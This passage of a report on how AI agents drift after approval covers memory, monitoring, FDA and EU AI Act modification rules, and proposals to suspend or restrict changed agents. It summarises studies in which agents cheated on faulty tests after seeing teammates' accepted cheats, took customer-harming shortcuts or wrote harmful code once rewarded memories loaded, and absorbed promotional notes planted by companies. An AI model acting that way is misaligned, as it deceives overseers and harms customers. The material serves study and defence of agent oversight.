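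However the notes arrive, they become part of the model's input. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, write that input as

x = [S ‖ M ‖ T ‖ q]

where S is the system prompt, M the memories, T the tool definitions and q the user's request. An operator can check the weights, S and T against approved hashes. If M changes, x still changes, and so do the probabilities of the agent's possible actions.

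Comparing assembled prompts would have caught Grok's retired instructions, but it can also miss changes in an agent's memory. In Anthropic's design, the system prompt gives the location of the memory folder, and the notes reach the model later, when the agent opens a file.

### Useful lessons, errors and planted notes

An operator could avoid the problem by turning memory off, but that can make the agent less useful. In GitHub's A/B test, developers merged 90% of the code changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't.

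Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. An agent that repeatedly summarizes its notes loses detail, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may adopt a clumsy workaround as its standard method. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant. One email set an employee's severance pay at £15,000, and another set a colleague's at £25,000. The assistant's memory merged the two amounts into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which appeared in neither email.

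Outsiders also plant notes in an agent's memory. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, designed to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

To tell a useful lesson from a garbled summary or an advertisement in an agent's memory, an operator has to know where each note came from and how it affects the agent's decisions.

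### A refund that earned a high rating

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code, keeping the model's weights the same throughout. Without memory, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests. With the saved strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

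The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. With these histories in memory, seven leading models took actions that harmed the customer or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show that models are susceptible to them, but not how often a working agent would build up such a history.

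Another of their experiments closely resembles the refund agent. A customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had refunded an unreasonable claim and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. One simulated history can't show how often this would happen, but if an agent can change this abruptly, a good test result from last month is weak evidence of how it behaves now.

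Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. The instruction raised the programming agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to only 66.9% and reduced the rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found that fixed instructions were not enough to protect against misleading memories.

### Harmless notes that add up

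If an agent makes more mistakes after six months, the cause may be a change in its inputs rather than its accumulated memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on an Enron employee's mailbox from the 20 months before August 2001. Violations such as leaking confidential information rose for agents both with and without memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the energy company approached collapse.

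The researchers built up an agent's memory from a stream of ordinary office work and saved a copy after every 200 interactions. To isolate the effect of memory, they gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy and again with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from a stored note.

In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, such violations generally became more common as memory grew. They reached about 30% to 50% of requests in systems that searched widely through old notes. A system that favored recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so real rates should be lower, but a random set of requests showed the same upward trend.

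Nobody had planted anything in these memories, and a reviewer reading the notes one by one would probably have approved nearly all of them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how slightly biased notes can likewise change an agent's behavior long before any single note triggers a safety filter.

Personal preferences stored in memory can also affect unrelated work. In one scenario from Dabas and colleagues, the agent's memory records that the user skims novels, and the agent then chooses a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalog. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such irrelevant preferences shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible.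 When they gave GPT-5.4 memories written for a different scenario, the gap between irrelevant preferences and neutral memories fell from 43 percentage points to 18.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents working in teams often read a shared memory that other agents wrote. According to tbreak, a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents found that false solutions to mathematics problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

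Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

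Those teams filled the file themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which problems they had. Vaid therefore also planted records and varied only the number of accepted cheats in them. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's rate was already high without one because the team instructions said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials with an accepted cheat.

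The habit carried over to new tasks, but mainly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting a new conversation may remove much of the effect, but it would not have protected the agents that Shao and colleagues tested, because those agents' saved notes contained the strategies or rewarded shortcuts themselves.

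Marking a cheat as rejected only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Deleting rejected work from a shared memory seems wiser than leaving it there with a warning, though Vaid did not test this.

### Measuring a shift in tool use

An agent's log of tool calls can reveal a change in behavior during live use. Suppose the refund agent mostly searched for orders when the retailer approved it, and now sends many more messages:

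| Tool | Share at approval (p) | Share now (q) | Midpoint (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Read | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Send | 5% | 25% | 15% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such distributions are. It compares each one with their midpoint and averages the results:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The first sum is 0.076 and the second is 0.053, so the divergence is about 0.065 bits. The scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tool in common.

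Two samples of tool calls from an unchanged agent will diverge somewhat by chance. With only 20 calls in each period, this divergence would average about 0.036 bits, so 0.065 would be weak evidence of a change. With 1,000 calls in each, the average would be below 0.001. The retailer can use the same permutation test as in logprob tracking, but should shuffle whole conversations rather than individual calls, because calls within a conversation depend on each other.

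Even if the 0.065 is reliable, the retailer can't tell from it whether the shift is bad. The formula uses only the shares, not what the tools do or whom the messages reach. The agent may have started sending confirmations that customers had been asking for, or it may be sending customers' addresses to strangers. The reverse shift, with sending falling from 25% to 5%, would also score 0.065. If the agent sent as many messages as before but to the wrong people, the divergence would be zero.

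In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) make the same point and suggest multiplying each outcome's share by its cost. If searching and reading cost nothing and each message causes $2 of harm on average, the expected loss per call rises from $0.10 to $0.50. Someone has to read a sample of the messages to estimate the $2.

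Customers may also have changed what they ask for. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) applies a related measure to the requests a system receives. Experts set the measure's weights, because a change in what users want matters more than a change in how formally they write.

### Checks on what an agent remembers

The most direct way to see how memory affects the agent is to run the same tests with memory loaded and with it empty. The retailer could run its 500 past claims with no memory, with the memory it approved in March, and with today's memory. If only today's memory produces more wrong payments, the new notes are the likely cause. If errors have risen in all three runs, the retailer should look at the model, the prompt or the tools. The agent must not save anything during the tests, because that would change the memory being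 tested.

Dated snapshots make this comparison possible. Anthropic saves a new version whenever a memory changes, but it may delete older versions after 30 days, so an operator whose agent runs for months has to export them. Snapshots can also help find the note that changed the agent. If the agent changed abruptly in the past 180 days and stayed that way, the retailer can test the snapshot from the middle of the period, discard the half that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. About eight rounds would identify the day of the change.

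A signed log of changes to an agent's memory shows where each note came from. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs every entry and lists its author, its source and the earlier entries it draws on. The system blocks a sensitive action if the notes behind it depend too heavily on an outside source. This could have stopped the refund agent from paying claims on the basis of a customer's remark that regular buyers needn't return goods. But much of what a customer service agent usefully learns comes from customers, so a strict rule would also block actions based on good notes.

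*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a log can't show an event that nobody recorded. The system it studies gives no approval until it has safely stored a record of that approval, and a memory system could likewise hold back each new note until its record is stored. The log should also include changes to how notes are ranked, because they affect what the model receives without altering any text. *MutMem* (2026) signs such changes. But if the agent draws a wrong lesson from a high rating, a signed log will correctly identify the agent as the author without showing that the lesson is wrong.

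Monitors that check memories as the agent retrieves them can act sooner. Before the agent acts, *DriftGuard* (2026) scores how much each retrieved memory contributes to drift. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% of memory-related violations in the medical practice and 98% in the university office. Its reported scores imply that about half of its alarms were false in the medical practice and about 60% in the university office. That false-alarm rate would be tolerable if an alarm only made the agent answer without its memory, but not if every alarm went to a clerk.

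Limiting what the agent may store prevents some of these problems. Anthropic warns that an agent that handles untrusted text could save malicious content that it trusts in later sessions, and recommends read-only memory for anything the agent doesn't need to change. The retailer could keep its returns policy in a read-only folder, give each customer a separate folder, and forbid the agent from saving ratings alongside refund decisions. It could also require every note to cite an order or a policy document, as Copilot's notes cite code. GitHub planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent citations, and its agents consistently caught them, though a false note with a plausible citation would be harder to catch.

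Expiry is a weaker safeguard. GitHub deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, but the clock may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses one, so a harmful note may never expire if the agent keeps using it. The retailer could instead have each note expire on a fixed date unless a person or a fresh check of its source renews it.

A reset removes harmful notes quickly, but a complete one also removes everything useful the agent has learned. Returning to the last snapshot that passed the tests loses less. Perrier and Bennett propose a recovery score that shows how well a correction has worked:

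R = 1 − (distance from the approved behavior after the correction) / (distance before it)

If the refund agent's divergence falls from 0.065 to 0.013 bits after the reset, R is 0.8. The remaining 0.013 bits may come from chance, a change in what customers ask for, or a change in the agent other than its memory.

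## When the law requires fresh approval: US medical devices and EU high-risk systems

An operator that has measured a change in its agent has to decide whether the earlier approval still covers it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has rules for when a changed medical device needs a new review, and the EU's AI Act has similar rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Both allow developers to get some changes approved in advance. Neither set of rules covers the retailer's refund agent, but the retailer could apply the same tests.

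### The FDA's plan for future changes

A company that sells a medical device in the US normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that keeps retraining its software could therefore have to apply for every update. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, an optional predetermined change control plan that the company submits with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

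The FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the reissued guidance also covers labeling and the changes that still need a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact.

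The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The earlier text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company also states how often it will update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every device will get the same ones.

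The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, so the company has to decide what counts as passing before it has any results.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 text, officials explained that the company should compare the device after each change with the device before any changes. It should also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

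When the company wants to make a change, it checks whether the plan's description includes the change and whether the company has followed the protocol and met the criteria. If so, it records the change and releases it. Otherwise it will probably have to apply again. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new application too. If the company departs from its plan, its device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

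### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyzes signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must still detect instability almost as often as the original, within a margin fixed in the plan.

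The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version detected 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The new version passes if the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate doesn't extend below 87%. If it detects 89% of 150 test episodes, the interval runs from about 84% to 94%, so the maker can't rule out a rate below 87%. If it detects 89% of 1,700 episodes, the interval runs from about 87.5% to 90.5%, and the new version passes.

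Comparing each update with the original version matters as much as the margin. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could each lose 2 points and pass, leaving the monitor detecting only 70% of episodes. The second of those updates would fail if it were compared with the original.

In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained monitor gives significantly fewer false alarms and stays within the margin. The maker updates the labeling, tells users and releases the new version without a new application.

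In the second scenario, the retrained monitor is as accurate as before but can also predict instability. The maker wants to advertise this ability, but the plan included no such claim and no method for testing predictions. The maker therefore has to apply again, even though the software has arguably improved.

A change described in a plan can still fall outside it if the company tests the change differently than the plan specifies. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new application because the FDA approved the testing method along with the change. The retailer would be in the same position if it promised to test updates on its 500 past claims and then used a different set.

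The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has published its own guidance on predetermined change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include safety components of regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider may do the assessment itself.

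A "substantial modification" makes the system legally new, and it then needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, sets out the definition in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it *and* it has at least one of two effects:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or
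- it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after release. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the first assessment and the technical documentation. The system still has to stay within the limits of that assessment. If a new assessment is needed, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules allows companies to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

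Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if the customer puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants. The original provider must then provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

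None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

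Guidance on what counts as a substantial modification is late too. The Commission's list of planned guidelines, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes a set on this topic. CERRE was still waiting for them in June, and they do not appear to have come out by early December. The draft guidelines the Commission published in May cover only which systems are high-risk.

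### Worked cases and open disputes

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to assess existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. If none of this was planned for in the first assessment, the changes are probably substantial, and the retailer becomes the provider.

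The answer is less clear when only one thing changes. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, or retrain it every year on the latest applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups of people. It might use a setting the vendor supplied to lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews without changing the code or the model. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. In that last case, CERRE's answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated.

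A provider therefore has a reason to describe future changes as broadly as it can. In the US, an FDA reviewer can reject a plan that is too vague. The EU arrangement looks weaker where the provider assesses its own system, because a broad description might face no outside objection until a regulator investigates.

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for its series of papers. These companies would benefit from a narrow definition, though CERRE says the views are the author's own. The paper also considers the risk that many small updates could add up to a large change even if none is substantial. It suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments of the total change, while acknowledging the extra cost.

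Connected systems may also become more dangerous in combination even though each one passes the legal test. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the second system's provider tested it with the old risk scores, so its alarms may become less reliable even though the second system hasn't changed.

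The Act also leaves unclear when testing an update counts as deploying it. It exempts development work before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. If a provider sends some users of a live high-risk system to a new version, as in an A/B test, regulators could treat the test as a deployment of a modified system. The refund agent's trial on a small share of real claims would raise this problem if the agent were high-risk. Article 60 allows such trials, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

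### The compute threshold for modified models

The AI Act has a separate rule for companies that modify a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind most agents. According to CERRE, a company may become the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models).

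The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that, as a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

Very few operators will reach this threshold. Retraining all of a model's weights takes roughly as much computing per token as the original training did, so if the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, the retailer would have to train it on more than about 3.3 trillion to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of past refund conversations would use about a millionth of the original computing.

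The threshold determines who has the duties of a model provider, such as documenting the model. It is a poor guide to whether an agent's approval should still apply, because deleting the refund agent's rule about logged returns takes no training but could change its decisions more than many rounds of fine-tuning.

### Both tests applied to the refund agent

The refund agent is not a medical device, and paying refunds is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. The nearest category is probably access to essential services, but the Commission's draft guidelines tie the part about private customers' finances to judging creditworthiness, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, explain. Suppose, however, that the retailer treats its March approval as if it were an FDA authorization or a first EU assessment:

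| Change | FDA test | EU test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Allowed if the plan describes it and it passes the planned tests | Allowed if the first assessment foresaw it; otherwise probably substantial |
| Reworded prompt | Depends on whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Depends on whether it affects compliance or purpose |
| New payment tool | New approval if it adds a function | Probably substantial if it adds an unforeseen power |
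| Six months of memory | Allowed only within limits set and tested in advance | Possibly exempt as planned learning, within the same kind of limits |

The retailer could write a plan that allows newer versions of the same model if each passes the retailer's tests on the 500 past claims, measured against the March version. But the FDA expects a protocol to describe how the company manages training data and retrains the model. A retailer that rents its model knows neither, so it could complete only the parts on testing and release. The EU definition depends only on whether the change was foreseen or planned in the first assessment, so it would accommodate a tested upgrade more easily. Both approaches work only if the retailer knows an upgrade has happened, which it may not if the provider keeps the old name.

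Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would need only a record under either legal system. Deleting the rule about logged returns would need new approval under both, because it removes a safeguard. Edits that look harmless are harder to classify, like the length limit that passed Anthropic's first tests of Claude Code. The retailer would have to test an edit before it could tell which legal category it belongs in.

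Two of the FDA's examples suggest where to draw the line between changes that need fresh approval and changes that don't. A company whose software examines photographs of skin may extend it to new smartphones without a new application if their cameras meet the specifications in its plan. A company whose software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes needs a new application if it trains the software to find collapsed lungs as well, even though the new function is just as accurate as the old one. If a retailer replaces its agent's payment tool with another company's tool that does exactly the same thing, the change resembles supporting a new smartphone. If the new tool can also issue store credit or pay into a different account, the change resembles adding a diagnosis. CERRE also gives outside tools and greater autonomy as examples of additions that could affect a system's compliance.

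The retailer's agent has built up six months of memory. Both regimes have rules for systems that learn during use, and under both the retailer would be expected to set limits beforehand. The FDA suggests boundaries on what automatic updates may change. The retailer could limit which sources the agent may take notes from and what the notes may cover. But it can't list the notes in advance, and notes that are each acceptable can together lead to bad decisions.

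It is also unclear whether the law treats an agent's memory as learning. The FDA's guidance on automatic updates concerns modifications to the AI model, and saved notes leave the model's weights unchanged. CERRE reads the EU exemption as possibly covering changes from user interactions, which is closer to what memory does. An operator that classified memory as ordinary data could argue that nothing had been modified, and would then miss one of the main ways an agent changes.

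The two tests agree on most of these cases. Both measure change from the version that received approval, and both let a planned change proceed without new approval if it stays within the limits set for it. A new purpose generally needs fresh approval even if the system performs well at it. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the testing method in advance and holds the company to it, while the EU definition focuses on what the change does.

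### Where rules for releases fit agents badly

Both regimes work best when one company makes a product, changes it occasionally and tests each version before release. Notes in the refund agent's memory don't get that test, because a note can affect the next claim as soon as the agent saves it. The retailer could hold new notes back for a week, run the 500 claims with them loaded, and then let the agent use them. The agent would learn more slowly, but each week's memory would be a version that the retailer could test, approve and restore.

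The number of changes is also a problem. Most of the 120 reworded tool descriptions that the retailer might receive in a year would be unpredictable and trivial, so a plan that names a few specific changes can't cover them. The plan could instead allow any rewording that passes the tests, but it would then also allow any harmful rewording that the tests miss.

The model's provider and the tools' developers can also change the agent without telling one another or the retailer. The AI Act gives new duties to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, but according to CERRE it does not appear to require that company to tell the original provider. It also contains few rules on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of changes. A retailer that wants notice from its suppliers should therefore require it in their contracts, and should also monitor the endpoints.

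An agent can acquire a new purpose that nobody chose. Suppose the refund agent's memory shows that some clerks settle disputed claims faster, and the agent starts sending them more work. Simon and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines treat allocating tasks by past performance as a potentially high-risk use. But the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the classification depends on the intended purpose, and the retailer intended only to pay refunds. The drafts treat connected agents as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. However, they don't clearly settle what happens when the purpose comes from the agent's own behavior. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this case and asks the Commission for guidance.

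Some of the reasons for approving an agent can stop holding even if the agent doesn't change, as when the retailer begins selling phones or loses the clerk who reviewed refunds. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the FDA asks companies whether they have a plan for monitoring performance in real use. Monitoring may reveal that the agent now makes costlier mistakes. But the tests for fresh approval apply only when the system is modified, so a change in the products on sale would not by itself trigger them. Some research proposals would switch off a changed system automatically, but neither test does so.

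The FDA is reconsidering its approach to devices that use generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) released a discussion paper and requested comments on how to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The framework's factors include how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber supports this structure but wants the FDA to refine it.

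Those two measures would work better for the refund agent than counting its updates. Raising its payment limit makes a wrong decision more expensive, and removing the clerk's review lets it act more independently. Either change would be a reason to review the approval, even if the model, prompt and tools matched their approved hashes.

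## Suspending a changed agent or narrowing its powers: two proposals from 2026

Somebody has to decide what a changed agent may do while it is under review. Suppose the refund agent's model changes on a Monday and the retailer needs until Thursday to rerun its 500 past claims. One proposal from 2026 would suspend the agent until then, while another would remove only the powers that the retailer can no longer justify.

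### Full suspension until the agent passes again

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) builds on how banks manage the risks of their statistical models. A bank keeps an inventory of its models and records whether each has passed its tests. Under the proposal, the inventory also controls the bank's agents by preventing any agent without the status "Validated" from running.

The bank first assigns each agent to a risk tier. It rates the agent's possible impact I from 1 to 10 and its autonomy A from 1 to 5. It also adds up weights for the agent's tools to get T, which it caps at 20. A tool that only reads internal data counts 0.5, and one that takes irreversible actions counts 5. The risk score is

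R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

A score of at least 28.5 puts an agent in Tier 1, and a score of at least 15.2 puts it in Tier 2. The refund agent makes routine payments without review, so its autonomy is 4. It has one tool that looks up orders and two that act irreversibly, by paying refunds and sending email, so T is 10.5. If its impact is rated 5, it scores 16.2 and is in Tier 2. An impact rating of 4 lowers the score to 13.8 and moves the agent to Tier 3, where the rules are looser.

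When the model's version changes, the process has four steps:

1. The software suspends the agent immediately.
2. It discards the agent's behavioral baseline and the recent activity it was comparing with that baseline.
3. The agent takes its full set of tests again, which also produces a new baseline.
4. The agent returns to work only if it passes.

Nobody can waive these steps for an agent in Tier 1 or 2. The baseline is an average of numerical representations of the agent's written reasoning from at least 500 test runs in Tier 1 or 200 in Tier 2. A new model may reason in different words, so comparing its reasoning with the old baseline could cause false alarms or false reassurance.

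A system prompt with the wrong hash also leads to suspension. If gradual drift in the agent's reasoning slightly exceeds the threshold, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps working. The software suspends the agent if the drift exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or if it stays over the threshold for more than two days in Tier 1 or five in Tier 2.

When an agent fails its tests, the software also blocks every agent that depends on its output, directly or through other agents. For example, if the refund agent fails and an accounting agent uses its payments to prepare the monthly report, the software blocks both.

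### Withdrawing only the powers that have lost support

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that each of an agent's powers depend on claims about the agent, and that each claim depend on evidence. The agent's owner sets an upper limit on its powers. A separate policy determines how much power the agent may use within that limit, based on the claims the evidence currently supports.

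Evidence has to be both valid and applicable. A report on tests of the March model is valid as long as it is genuine and has not expired. It stops applying when the retailer switches models, because it no longer describes the agent in use.

After a change, the software finds the evidence that depended on the old conditions and checks whether it still applies. It withdraws any claim that has lost its support, and the policy then sets the agent's new powers. If these differ from the old ones, the software raises a version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch. A gateway rejects any action that carries an older number, so an action approved before the change cannot be carried out after it.

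Shajari's main example is an agent that trades shares. Its ceiling is $30,000 per order, and under normal conditions the policy lets it place real orders of up to $10,000 by itself. One piece of evidence supports the claims about its model and strategy, and it assumes a particular model, a market no worse than moderately unsettled, and price data at most 30 seconds old.

The market then enters conditions in which nobody has tested the agent. The agent has not changed, but the evidence no longer applies, so both claims lose their support and the agent loses the right to execute orders. It may still analyze shares and propose orders of up to $1,000 in a simulated account, but a person must approve them. When the market returns to normal, the evidence applies again and the software restores the agent's earlier powers.

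Replacing the model has a similar effect. If nobody has tested the new model well enough, the agent in Shajari's example can still analyze shares and make recommendations, but it cannot place orders.

The policy determines how cautious the response is. In one of Shajari's tests, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading real money after the same market change, up to $5,000 per order. In the stricter sample policy, live trading requires nine claims, about such things as the data, the broker's systems and the agent's use of tools, and losing any one of them ends live trading. This is close to suspension for the agent's most dangerous power. The advantage over full suspension is that the agent can continue its less dangerous work.

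### The cost of a stopped agent

Stopping the refund agent could cost more than letting it make mistakes. Suppose it handles 140 claims a day, averaging $35 each, and the new model raises its error rate by two percentage points. If each error costs the price of a claim, the extra errors cost about $98 a day. A clerk who needs five minutes per claim would take almost 12 hours to do the same work, which costs about $290 at $25 an hour. On these figures, suspension saves money only if the new model raises the error rate by more than about six points. But the retailer won't know the actual increase until it has tested the model, and it might be much larger if, for example, the new version pays every claim.

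For a planned upgrade, the retailer can avoid most of this cost by testing a copy of the agent on the new model while the old version keeps working. It has no time to do this when a change is unannounced. If several agents use the same model, a strict rule would also suspend all of them at once.

False alarms add to the burden. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a common way of setting the drift threshold flagged about 90% of unchanged Tier 1 agents in their simulation. The method set the threshold by comparing two halves of the 500 test runs, but the monitor would later compare all 500 with only 100 live runs, a smaller sample that varies more by chance. Matching the sample sizes solved the problem. With the faulty threshold, somebody would have had to clear nearly every Tier 1 agent within two days to keep it running.

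Attackers can also exploit either proposal. Shajari warns of "authority-denial attacks", in which someone gives the system unfavorable information about an agent so that the agent loses its powers. A false alarm does more damage under a suspension rule than under a rule that narrows powers, because suspension stops all of the agent's work.

Narrowing an agent's powers can save less time than it seems to. If the refund agent may only propose payments, a clerk has to read 140 proposals a day, and doing so carefully might take nearly as long as working without the agent. A clerk who approves everything saves time, but then the untested model is in effect still paying refunds. Lowering the agent's own payment limit from $200 to $25 might work better, because the agent could still pay many small claims and no single mistake could cost more than $25.

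An opinion piece from the technology publisher O'Reilly proposes matching the response to the size of the drift. Small shifts in behavior would lead to closer monitoring or human review of risky actions. For larger shifts, the agent would lose its access to sensitive systems or some of its autonomy, and for severe ones it would be suspended. The piece gives no thresholds, and the size of a shift is a poor predictor of the harm it may do, as the measures of tool use showed. It would be safer to base the response on which power the change affects and how much harm misuse of that power could do.

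### Who has to prove what

Under full suspension, the operator has to show that the new version is fit to work. The best argument for this rule is that nobody needs to know in advance how a change might matter. Even an edit that looks as harmless as Claude Code's length limit can make an agent worse.

Shajari also puts part of the burden on the operator, since the agent may take only those consequential actions that its owner has listed. But when something changes, the agent loses its powers only if the software has a recorded link between them and what changed. Without that link, the agent keeps its powers until somebody notices the dependence.

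Such gaps are easy to leave. Suppose the retailer writes this map for the refund agent:

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions assumed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays only for logged returns | Results on 500 past claims | March model and March prompt | Pay refunds |
| Its emails are accurate | A clerk's review of 200 emails | March prompt | Email customers |

The retailer forgot that the emails also depend on the model. After the model changes, the agent can no longer pay refunds, but it can still email customers and promise them money that nobody has approved.

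Shajari acknowledges that the tests cover only links that somebody has declared. They don't show that a map is complete, or that it takes less work to maintain than a plain list of which changes affect which permissions. For agents that learn, the framework lets operators choose a stricter rule that withdraws selected powers until new evidence arrives. The retailer could apply that rule to every change its map does not cover and withdraw all irreversible powers until someone has examined the change. This would keep most of the benefit of narrowing and prevent the agent from making payments after an unexamined change just because someone forgot to declare a link.

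Both proposals also depend on detecting the change. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposal, the software checks the model's version with the provider every hour in Tier 1, every day in Tier 2 and every week in Tier 3. This check would miss the change if the provider replaced a model without changing its name or version number. Shajari's software likewise leaves the agent's old powers in place until a monitor reports the change.

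### Evidence from simulations and self-written tests

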